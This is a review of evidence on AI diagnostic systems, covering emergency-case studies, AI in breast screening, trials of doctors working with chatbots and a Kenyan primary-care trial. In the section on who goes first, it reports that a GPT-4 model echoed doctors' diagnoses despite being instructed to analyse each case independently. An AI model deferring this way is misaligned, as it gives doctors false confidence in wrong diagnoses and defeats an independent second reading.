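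Other objections concern the cases and are harder to fix. The team had removed patients whose diagnosis was ambiguous, and each remaining case had one of eight main diagnoses. The hospital had admitted all of these patients, so the set left out people whom an emergency department sends home. The team later added 80 cases to test decisions about admission and discharge, and one referee called MIRA's performance on them impressive.

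The simulated patient was also unusually helpful. The team built it from discharge summaries, which doctors write once they know the outcome, and a referee called it "a perfect historian". The team responded with 933 audits of its answers and a set of adversarial tests. These satisfied the referee that the simulated patient was robust, although only a trial with real patients could remove the concern.

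MIRA also had more information than the doctors because it requested about 51% of the available blood tests, while they requested roughly 30%. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026) that this alone could explain the higher accuracy. If so, a hospital could get some of the same benefit by having its doctors order more blood tests. The team defended the extra testing by saying that MIRA over-ordered only blood tests, which are cheap and do little harm, and not scans.

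Xing adds that most of MIRA's lead came from conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis and pancreatitis. Both MIRA and the doctors did worst on pneumonia and urinary tract infections, where the gap between them was smallest. A later system relied heavily on one kind of test to diagnose pancreatitis. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) hid the results for lipase and amylase, two enzymes that rise when the pancreas is inflamed, and their system's accuracy on pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points. Hiding the scans or the routine blood tests made no difference.

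### Newer models and live patients

GPT-4o and o1 were old by the time these studies came out, and newer models do better on similar cases. In a November 2026 study, Bao and colleagues, whose team includes three of MIRA's authors, ran an updated MIRA on 546 emergency admissions. MIRA was right 91.7% of the time with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 86.1% with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The four board-certified physicians in the earlier MIRA study scored 77.6% on 290 admissions, but those covered fewer diseases, so the figures are not directly comparable. Bao and colleagues did adjust the score of their own system, Decision2Care, for the mix of diseases, and it came to 84.6%.

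Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator simulates a panel of experts who decide together what to ask and test next. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that, in a study published in *Science* in October 2026, the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on over 300 highly unusual cases. Its tests also cost less than the doctors' did, so better accuracy does not necessarily require more testing. But the doctors could use only textbooks and the internet, whereas a general physician facing such a case would normally call a specialist.

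These studies are less independent than they look. Brodeur's emergency patients came from Beth Israel Deaconess, as did the cases for MIRA, for Bao and colleagues and for the emergency part of the Microsoft study. The last three used MIMIC-IV, a public database of that hospital's records. If the hospital's patients or note-taking style suit LLMs, all four results are too high. One of MIRA's referees also noted that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o on MIMIC-IV.

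AI's lead over doctors has been less clear with live patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested Google's AMIE on people who came to a primary care clinic with urgent concerns. AMIE and the clinic's doctors produced diagnoses and treatment plans of similar overall quality, even though AMIE could only exchange text messages and had no access to medical records. Xing notes, however, that the doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. In a later simulation with 100 scenarios and 21 primary care doctors, AMIE matched the doctors and sometimes did better.

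Researchers are also starting to test whether AI can give the kind of second opinion that a team of specialists gives. For the benchmark *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (October 2026) took 300 published cases and had each of eight AI models play several specialists, then merge their opinions into one report. Doctors rated reports on 110 of the cases, and the researchers used these ratings to calibrate an LLM that graded 3,040 reports on the other 190. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol did best on every component. The merged reports also scored higher than the main specialist's opinion alone.

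This benchmark included no doctors, so it can't show whether the reports are better than a human team's. GPT-5.6-Sol also reached consensus in the fewest rounds, but quick agreement is not a sign of accuracy. Bokov and colleagues warn that pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority view. They also point out that when two human specialists disagree, researchers cannot always establish which was right.

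### What written records leave out

A medical record contains what someone else saw, heard and thought worth writing down. A doctor who presses on a patient's abdomen and notes that the lower right side is tender has done much of the work of diagnosing appendicitis before any software reads the note. Bao and colleagues measured how much their system depended on such findings. It gave the correct final diagnosis in 59.3% of runs with the patient's history alone, and in 86.5% with examination findings and test results.

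Some of this gap will close as AI systems take in more than text. In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) ran an AI agent through four simulated emergencies in which it had to interpret speech, images and text in real time. It stabilised the patients and solved the cases. But simulated patients leave out embarrassing symptoms or misremember when the pain began only if the designers thought to include this.

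A correct diagnosis can also come with poor care. *KlinikeBench* (2026) scores 31 models on their diagnoses and on whether they ask the necessary questions and complete the required steps. Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7% of cases correctly but met all the requirements in only 29.4%. GPT-5.3-Codex diagnosed 84.4% correctly and met them all in 3.6%. These scores show that diagnostic accuracy is a poor guide to the rest of the job, but not that doctors give better care, since doctors might also do badly on such a strict measure. In an emergency department, the rest of the job includes deciding who needs treatment first and who can go home. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that these decisions often matter more there than the exact diagnosis.

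Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of diseases. Half of Bao's 546 patients had appendicitis or an inflamed gallbladder. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 99.2% of the appendicitis cases but only 53.3% of the 21 pneumonia cases. If all 12 diseases had been equally common and its accuracy on each had stayed the same, its overall score would have been about 82% instead of 91.7%. The doctors' scores would also have changed, perhaps by a different amount.

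A bigger problem is that most people with a given symptom have none of the diseases in the test. Suppose a program detects 90% of appendicitis cases and wrongly diagnoses appendicitis in 5% of other patients. In a test set of 1,000 records, 300 of them from patients with appendicitis, it diagnoses appendicitis 305 times and is right 270 times, or 89%. If 1,000 people visit a clinic with stomach ache and 20 have appendicitis, it makes the diagnosis 67 times and is right 18 times, or 27%. The program's error rates are the same in both cases, but a doctor who trusted its diagnoses as much as the test seemed to justify would send many people without appendicitis to a surgeon.

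### From accuracy to authority

An arbiter mostly sees cases on which other people disagree, and an AI system's overall accuracy may not predict its accuracy on those cases well. Suppose two doctors see the same 100 patients and agree on 60, while on each of the other 40 one doctor is right and the other wrong. A system that correctly diagnoses 57 of the first group and 20 of the second is 77% accurate overall, but it is right in only half of the disputed cases, no better than a coin toss. Before giving a system this role, a hospital would need to test it on disputed cases alone, using a later biopsy, a later scan or the course of the illness as the reference standard.

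The evidence better supports letting AI make the final decision in cases where it is very confident. Decision2Care attaches a probability to each of its answers. In the half of admissions where it was most confident, it was right 98.5% of the time, with four errors in about 269 cases. Its accuracy on the other half works out at roughly 75%. Sorting like this would make it worthwhile to divide cases between AI and doctors. But the disputed cases are probably mostly in the less confident half, and a hospital would have to check that high confidence still meant high accuracy for its own patients.

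Rodman described a more modest use to Narang, saying the most obvious one for this technology is to watch for signs that a doctor is heading in the wrong direction. For that, a system only has to be right often enough to make a second look worthwhile. A false alarm takes some of the doctor's time or leads to an unnecessary test, but it replaces a correct diagnosis with a wrong one only if the doctor defers to it.

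A second look can also produce new evidence. One of Bao's patients had pain in the upper right abdomen soon after surgeons had removed the patient's gallbladder. From the history alone, Decision2Care gave an 89% probability to an inflamed gallbladder, even though the patient no longer had one, and 5% to a blood clot in the lungs. The clot was the correct diagnosis, and its probability rose to 45% after a scan of the abdomen and 96% after a scan of the chest. If two doctors had disagreed about this patient at the start, the system's verdict would have favored the wrong diagnosis, while a chest scan would have settled the disagreement.

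## AI as a second reader in breast screening

Breast screening regularly produces disputed cases, and a biopsy or the woman's later health often shows who was right. Researchers have tested AI in this setting in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women. They have also studied what human arbitrators do when the AI flags a cancer they cannot see.

### How double reading works

A radiographer takes two X-rays of each breast. Two trained readers, usually radiologists, separately examine the four images and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests or clear her until the next round. If both clear her, she gets a normal result. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a pair or panel of readers reviews the images and makes the final decision. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want a recall. Recalled women have more imaging and, if something still looks suspicious,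 a biopsy.

Readers often disagree about real cancers. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that, for 23% of the cancers a screening programme found, one of the two readers had cleared the mammogram. But most disputed cases are false alarms. *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024) describes two years of arbitration at one UK unit, where the panel discussed 815 women, recalled 312 and found 40 cancers.

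Arbitrators catch most of the cancers referred to them. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, arbitrators recalled 91.2% of the women with cancer and cleared 52.5% of those without. But they also dismiss some cancers. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) examined interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, in a Swiss programme. A panel had discussed 26.1% of them at the previous screening.

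AI can enter this process at several points, and some programmes combine them:

- Before anyone reads the images, software can sort them by risk, so that one person reads the low-risk images and two read the rest.
- Software can replace the second reader, and arbitrators then settle its disagreements with the first.
- Software can act as a safety check, either by warning a reader who has just cleared a suspicious image or by sending a case to arbitration after both readers have cleared it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* tested the second of these arrangements.
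- Arbitrators can look at the software's marks on the images before they make the final decision.

### Two large studies

The MASAI trial in Sweden and the PRAIM study in Germany compared reading with AI to ordinary double reading. Only MASAI assigned women at random. In PRAIM, radiologists chose when to use the AI, and the PRAIM rates in the table are statistically adjusted for those choices.

| | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, without | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, without |
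|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 20.9 | 19.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | Two per woman | Two per woman |

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how the MASAI trial worked. The program Transpara (version 1.7.0) scored each set of images from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score, and after reading an image they could turn on marks around suspicious spots. Radiologists using the program found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the control group, with only seven more false alarms and 44% fewer readings.

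MASAI tested AI as a screener and adviser, not as an arbiter. A radiologist looked at every image, and the program never cleared or recalled anyone. Because its assessment did not count as a vote, it created few extra disputes. With AI, radiologists took 3.8% of cases to a consensus meeting, compared with 3.7% without it.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers over the next two years, because finding more cancers does not prove that screening misses fewer dangerous ones. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to test whether the rate with AI was at most 20% higher than without it. The estimate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, which is within that limit.

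Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the result as "fewer missed cancer cases". There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers as saying the study "was not powered to show superiority". The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, which is encouraging but rests on even smaller numbers.

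The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers diagnosed at screening or in the following two years, compared with 73.8% without AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The gain comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, and some may never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade tumours most likely to be harmless, with three in each group.

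PRAIM used a program called Vara MG, which tagged images that looked clearly normal and had a "safety net" that warned radiologists when they had just cleared a highly suspicious image. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, estimate that AI raised detection by 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) without raising recalls.

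That estimate depends heavily on the statistical correction. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read images tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. The uncorrected detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without it, so the correction increased the difference from 0.4 to 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues got similar results with several other methods, and the randomised MASAI trial also found a higher detection rate with AI. However, some of the PRAIM researchers work for the company that makes the software, and at publication the study had no results on interval cancers.

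In PRAIM, two radiologists still read every image, so the number of readings did not fall. They spent an average of 39 seconds on images tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others, but normal images are probably quicker to read anyway. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would happen if nobody read the images tagged as normal. Radiologists would have 56.7% fewer images to read, and detection would still be 16.7% higher than without AI. More than half of all women would then receive a result without a radiologist reading their images. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers in images that the software had tagged as normal, and in that scenario all 20 women would have received a normal result.

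### When arbitrators overrule the AI

Radiologists in both studies often rejected the AI's warnings. MASAI's program labelled about 1% of images as extra high risk. The radiologists had instructions to recall the women concerned unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. In PRAIM, radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues did not yet know how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were also for cancers.

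*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports an NHS study of mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, most of them taken in 2016. The researchers checked which women had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. They kept the first reader's original decision and replaced the second reader's with that of a Google AI system (version 1.2). Pairs drawn from 22 NHS readers then arbitrated the cases under each centre's usual rules and could see the AI's marks. For comparison, the same readers arbitrated the cases that the two original human readers had sent to arbitration.

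The final decisions were about equally accurate with and without AI. Sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without, and specificity was 96.8% with AI and 96.5% without. Sensitivity looks low because the count includes cancers found up to three years after screening. AI halved the number of ordinary readings but increased arbitrations by 53%. Warren and colleagues estimate a 40% overall reduction in reading time, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

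Google's system had seemed able to find cancers earlier. Imperial College London reports that in a companion study the AI detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, and flagged a quarter of interval cancers. Most of this advantage disappeared at arbitration. The table shows the share of later cancers for which a reader or the AI had recommended recall, and the share still recalled after arbitration.

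| Cancers that appeared later | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between screening rounds | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| At the next round | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

Arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 appeared between rounds, and 52 were found at the next round. The arbitrators also correctly dismissed 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, avoiding about 25 needless recalls for each cancer they dismissed. The human veto therefore led to far fewer errors than letting the AI decide would have. But many women would consider a 1-in-25 chance of cancer a good reason for more tests, so weighting each error by its harm could favor letting the AI decide.

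Arbitrators seem to have been barely able to tell the AI's early detections from its false alarms. Warren and colleagues' percentages imply that the AI flagged about 105 of the 371 cancers that appeared later. Arbitrators dismissed 80 of those (roughly 76%) and 74% of the false alarms. They would have done about as well on these two groups by rejecting three-quarters of the flags at random. They were much better at recognising the cancers that the original readers had also found.

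The AI would not necessarily have saved all 80 women from a later diagnosis. Experts had marked the true location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 overruled cases. The AI marked only the right place in 24 of them, and the right place along with false marks in another 20. In 36, it correctly flagged cancer but marked the wrong spot, where further tests might have found nothing. In the remaining four, the woman had more than one cancer and the AI located only one.

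The arbitrators also had information that the AI lacked. About three-quarters of the women in whose cases the AI was overruled had earlier mammograms, which this version of the AI does not use, and a spot that has not changed in three years looks less worrying. The arbitrators could see the AI's boxes but not how confident it was in each one or why it had drawn them. Warren and colleagues suggest showing confidence scores, adding earlier images to the model, and perhaps sending the AI's most confident cases straight to recall.

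Readers may also learn when to trust the software. Only one of the 22 had used AI before. They worked on old cases, so a wrong decision harmed nobody and they never found out which cancers they had dismissed. MASAI's radiologists learned what happened to the women they recalled. Detection was about 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 women, and 29% higher by the end of the trial. Hernström and colleagues think growing trust in the software may be part of the reason, but chance could also explain a change of this size.

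### When the AI is wrong

An early experiment found much more deference to AI than the London arbitrators showed. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

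| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the supposed AI was wrong. Five radiology societies cite this result in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, where they also warn of the opposite error, rejecting good advice. The danger is probably smaller in ordinary screening than in the experiment. The radiologists had just watched the system get ten cases right, and it then got 30% of cases wrong. In ordinary use, a program that was wrong that often would soon lose its users' trust. A wrong BI-RADS rating also doesn't always change the patient's care.

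Later work with a real AI system found that AI can make readers miss more cancers while raising fewer false alarms. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists did double reading and consensus discussions without AI, then repeated them with AI at least six weeks later. With AI, sensitivity fell from 84% to 78%, while specificity rose from 67% to 85%. Half of the women in this study had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening, and readers who see that many cancers may behave differently. MASAI found no such loss of sensitivity in real screening.

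*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons radiologists in training gave for changing their assessments after seeing the AI's. When they changed a rating, they said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, they mainly cited trust in the AI. Such a reader keeps the same rating but may be less inclined to look at the image again.

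### Why breast screening suits AI

The software's task is narrow, because it gets the same four views of every woman and only has to estimate whether she has cancer. Programmes can also set aside cases it was not built for. Google's system excluded 8.7% of the London women, including those with implants or extra images, and two people would still have to read these women's mammograms.

Biopsies and follow-up provide both training data and an independent reference standard. Vara's developers trained and tested their models on more than two million images. Evaluation also requires large numbers of women, because screening finds cancer in only about six in 1,000. Few other areas of medicine could support a trial as large as MASAI, but even with almost 106,000 women, it could not establish whether AI reduces interval cancers.

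AI that works well in one screening programme may still do worse in another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled studies of AI working alone and estimated a 0.89 probability that it would give a woman with cancer a higher score than a woman without. In a new setting, that probability could plausibly range from 0.73 (poor) to 0.96 (excellent). One reason may be differences in equipment. Siemens machines produced only 0.9% of the images used to train Google's system, and on Siemens images, a human paired with the AI found a share of cancers 5.7 percentage points lower than two humans did. That comparison included only 35 cancers, so it justifies further testing but does not prove a fault.

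Newer software may not resolve the disputes that matter most, those over cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave their highest score to about 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening.

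## What happens when doctors work with AI

The arbitrators in London dismissed most of the cancers that the AI had flagged early, and doctors who work with chatbots also fail to use much of the good advice they get. The best-known evidence is a 2023 experiment with GPT-4, a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. Later trials with better-designed tools or newer models found that AI does improve doctors' answers. Doctors with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone in any of these later trials.

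### Fifty doctors and GPT-4

In a 2023 experiment reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on real patients. About half of the doctors were still in training. They randomly chose 25 of the doctors to use ChatGPT with GPT-4 alongside their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. The other 25 had only the usual resources. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

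Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval, −4 to 8). *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that this result rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases.

Some of the doctors probably ignored excellent advice, but the answers on their screens may also have been worse than the ones that scored 92%. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds, whereas the doctors wrote theirs without any training, and eight of the 50 had never used an LLM. The score for GPT-4 alone is also imprecise because it comes from only three runs on six cases. The 95% confidence interval for its lead over doctors without AI ran from 2 to 30 points.

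The scoring may have helped GPT-4 too. Each case was worth 19 points, with 15 for the list of diagnoses and the evidence for and against them, and two for the final diagnosis. A doctor with ten minutes per case may reach the right diagnosis without writing down all the evidence. The trial did not test any of these explanations, so it cannot show how much of the gap came from doctors rejecting correct advice.

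### Deciding what to do next

Goh's team then tested GPT-4 on management decisions, meaning what to do for a patient once the likely diagnosis is known. In *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, Cohen gives the example of a hospital patient whose scan shows a large mass in the upper part of a lung. The doctor could order a biopsy now or more imaging first. The better choice depends partly on whether the patient tends to miss appointments and whether they would accept an invasive procedure.

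In the study reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, ninety-two doctors, half of them using GPT-4, judged five cases. A panel of experts had agreed on the scoring rules beforehand. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review published in October 2026, doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). They also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Some of the gain may come from that extra time, since a doctor who writes for longer can cover more of what the scorers are looking for.

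Cohen reports that the doctors with GPT-4 did as well as GPT-4 alone, and that GPT-4 alone did better than the doctors without it. Jonathan Chen of Stanford, a senior author of both trials, had claimed for years that a human and a computer together would beat either alone. He said the study challenges researchers to think more critically about that claim.

Doctors may find it easier to accept help with a plan than with a diagnosis, because they can add a chatbot's suggestion to a plan but have to drop their own diagnosis to accept a different one. This may be why GPT-4 helped in the second trial and not in the first, though the trials also differed in their cases and scoring.

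### Who should go first

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025; final results published in 2026) reused the six diagnostic vignettes with a version of GPT-4 set up to work with doctors. They instructed the model to make its own assessment, compare it with the doctor's, point out where the two disagreed, and criticise both. Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw the AI's assessment before writing their own. The other 43 wrote their own answers first, pasted them into the chatbot along with the case, and could then revise them.

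| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's assessment second | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's assessment first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups did better with AI than doctors did without it, but the differences between the last three rows could easily be due to chance. The study also had no separate control group, so the 75% is the average for the first answers of the 43 doctors who saw the AI second. These doctors knew they would get another chance, so they may not have tried as hard at first, and a second look can improve an answer even without new advice. But in the 2023 experiment, doctors without AI had a median score of 74% on the same cases, which suggests the 43 doctors did not reduce their effort much.

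GPT-4 alone also did about as well as before, with a median of 89.5% compared with 92%, so the model's ability can't explain why doctors gained so much more from it this time. The new design probably helped. A member of the research team showed each group how to paste in the whole case, and the software set out the disagreements for the doctors to consider. But these doctors were also more used to AI, with 27 of the 70 using it at least weekly, compared with eight of the 50 in the earlier trial.

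The final diagnosis and next steps were the part of the test closest to a real decision. On this part, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Among doctors who saw it second, scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Eleven of the 12 falls were by one point out of four, but they show that the AI sometimes led doctors to abandon a better answer.

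The AI also deferred to the doctors. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but it received the case and the answers together. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses for the same case 48% of the time when it had received them, but only 3% of the time when it had not.

Such an AI is a poor second reader, because when it agrees with the doctor, it may just be repeating what the doctor wrote. A doctor with a wrong diagnosis could become more confident in it. The software could instead send the AI only the patient's details and hold back the doctor's answers until the AI has given its own. Doctors could still write their answers first, and the software would then compare two independent assessments.

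### Good advice that doctors leave out

Newer models have not closed the gap between what AI suggests and what doctors use. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark built from 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, from ordering a blood test to prescribing a particular drug. Three panelists judged how far each action's benefits outweighed its harms. A system loses points for recommending a harmful action and for leaving out a useful one.

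The researchers tested 20 recent LLMs and four medical AI tools that search the medical literature before answering. Depending on the system, following its advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no care. But the patients' own doctors would have done something, so the more useful comparison is with doctors.

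For the 2026 version of the study, 101 attending physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked, including AI. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour one condition. The doctors' plans were better when they had access to AI, but still scored lower than those of many AI systems working alone.

Many doctors hardly used the AI. Some never opened it, and those who did sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. Doctors who used AI scored much higher than those who did not, but the comparison wasn't randomized. More able or careful doctors may have been more likely to use it, or doctors may have used it for particular kinds of cases. Sending more messages was not associated with higher scores.

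When Wu and colleagues read the conversations, they found many appropriate recommendations from GPT-5.4 that the doctors had left out of their plans. They calculated that if the doctors had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' plans or GPT-5.4's advice. The doctors must therefore have included useful steps that GPT-5.4 had missed.

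The calculation probably overstates the benefit for patients. Raters considered only medical harm, not cost, so a plan with several unnecessary but harmless tests would be marked down only slightly, even though a patient might miss some of the appointments. Many of the omissions concerned follow-up and advice to the patient, which some doctors would handle without writing them down. The automatic grader was also strict about anything a plan only implied.

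If doctors seldom adopt AI's correct advice, another AI could review the AI's answers instead. Wu and colleagues had models revise or merge each other's answers and found that this could reduce harmful errors if a strong model produced the final answer. Models did an average of 2.6 points better when they reviewed a different model's answer than when they reviewed their own. This fits the finding that LLMs share many but not all of their errors. A panel of weaker models, or suitable models in the wrong order, could make the advice worse.

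These four trials are not fully independent, because Chen and Rodman co-wrote all of them and two used the same six vignettes. But Bokov and colleagues cite meta-analyses from 2026 that also found that doctors with LLMs diagnosed more accurately, on average, than doctors without them. The benefit varied widely between studies, and there was a substantial risk that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

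### AI Consult in Nairobi

Vignettes can't show whether patients get better. The largest tests with patients come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and treats people without a doctor present. Officers use AI Consult, a tool that runs on GPT-4o and shows them green, yellow or red alerts as they type. Officers can leave a yellow alert unopened, but they have to acknowledge a red one before going on.

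Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, described one such alert in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his high heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. She said she would otherwise have sent him home.

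Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians reviewed the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. The clinicians also seem to have learned from the tool to avoid some mistakes, since the share of their visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

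All but one of the study's authors worked for Penda or OpenAI, which both had an interest in a good result. The reviewers also saw only the written record. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, so a visit could look better on paper even if the patient received the same care. LLM reviews showed a larger benefit than physician reviews, including a 22% reduction in treatment errors when GPT-4.1 was the reviewer. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

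Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a trial at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice to develop the tool, but had no part in the study.

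Six Kenyan family physicians rated a sample of 2,000 visits. With AI, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the notes. Visits took about 11 minutes in both groups. Using the LLM cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower. However, clinicians with and without AI gave antibiotics to feverish patients about equally often.

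The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning to a clinic with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or the wrong drug. Research staff telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 included 1, which means no difference, so the trial did not establish any effect on patients.

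Few treatments failed in either group, which made an effect hard to detect. Agweyu and colleagues had planned a trial large enough to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, but few medical tools halve failure rates. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the authors, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

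Some features of the trial may also have hidden a benefit. Clinicians in the two groups worked in the same buildings and could pass on what they had learned. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, so there may have been less for AI to improve than at an ordinary clinic.

### Why the adjustment reversed the result

The odds of treatment failure were about 8% higher with AI in the raw figures, but 23% lower after adjustment. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but it probably occurred because the two groups saw patients at different clinics.

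The trial randomised clinicians, not patients, and the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of those in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients from those clinics will look worse even if the AI has no effect.

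An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result. Clinic A has sicker patients, and most of the AI group went there.

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) | 96 of 4,000 (2.4%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 90 of 5,000 (1.8%) | 104 of 5,000 (2.1%) |

AI cuts failures by a fifth at each clinic, yet the AI group has more failures overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each clinic shows the true effect.

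The trial's adjusted analysis does something similar. It estimates how much AI changes the odds of failure while allowing each clinic and each clinician to have a different underlying failure rate. A few busy clinicians whose patients often come back could push up their group's raw total, but they have less influence on the adjusted result.

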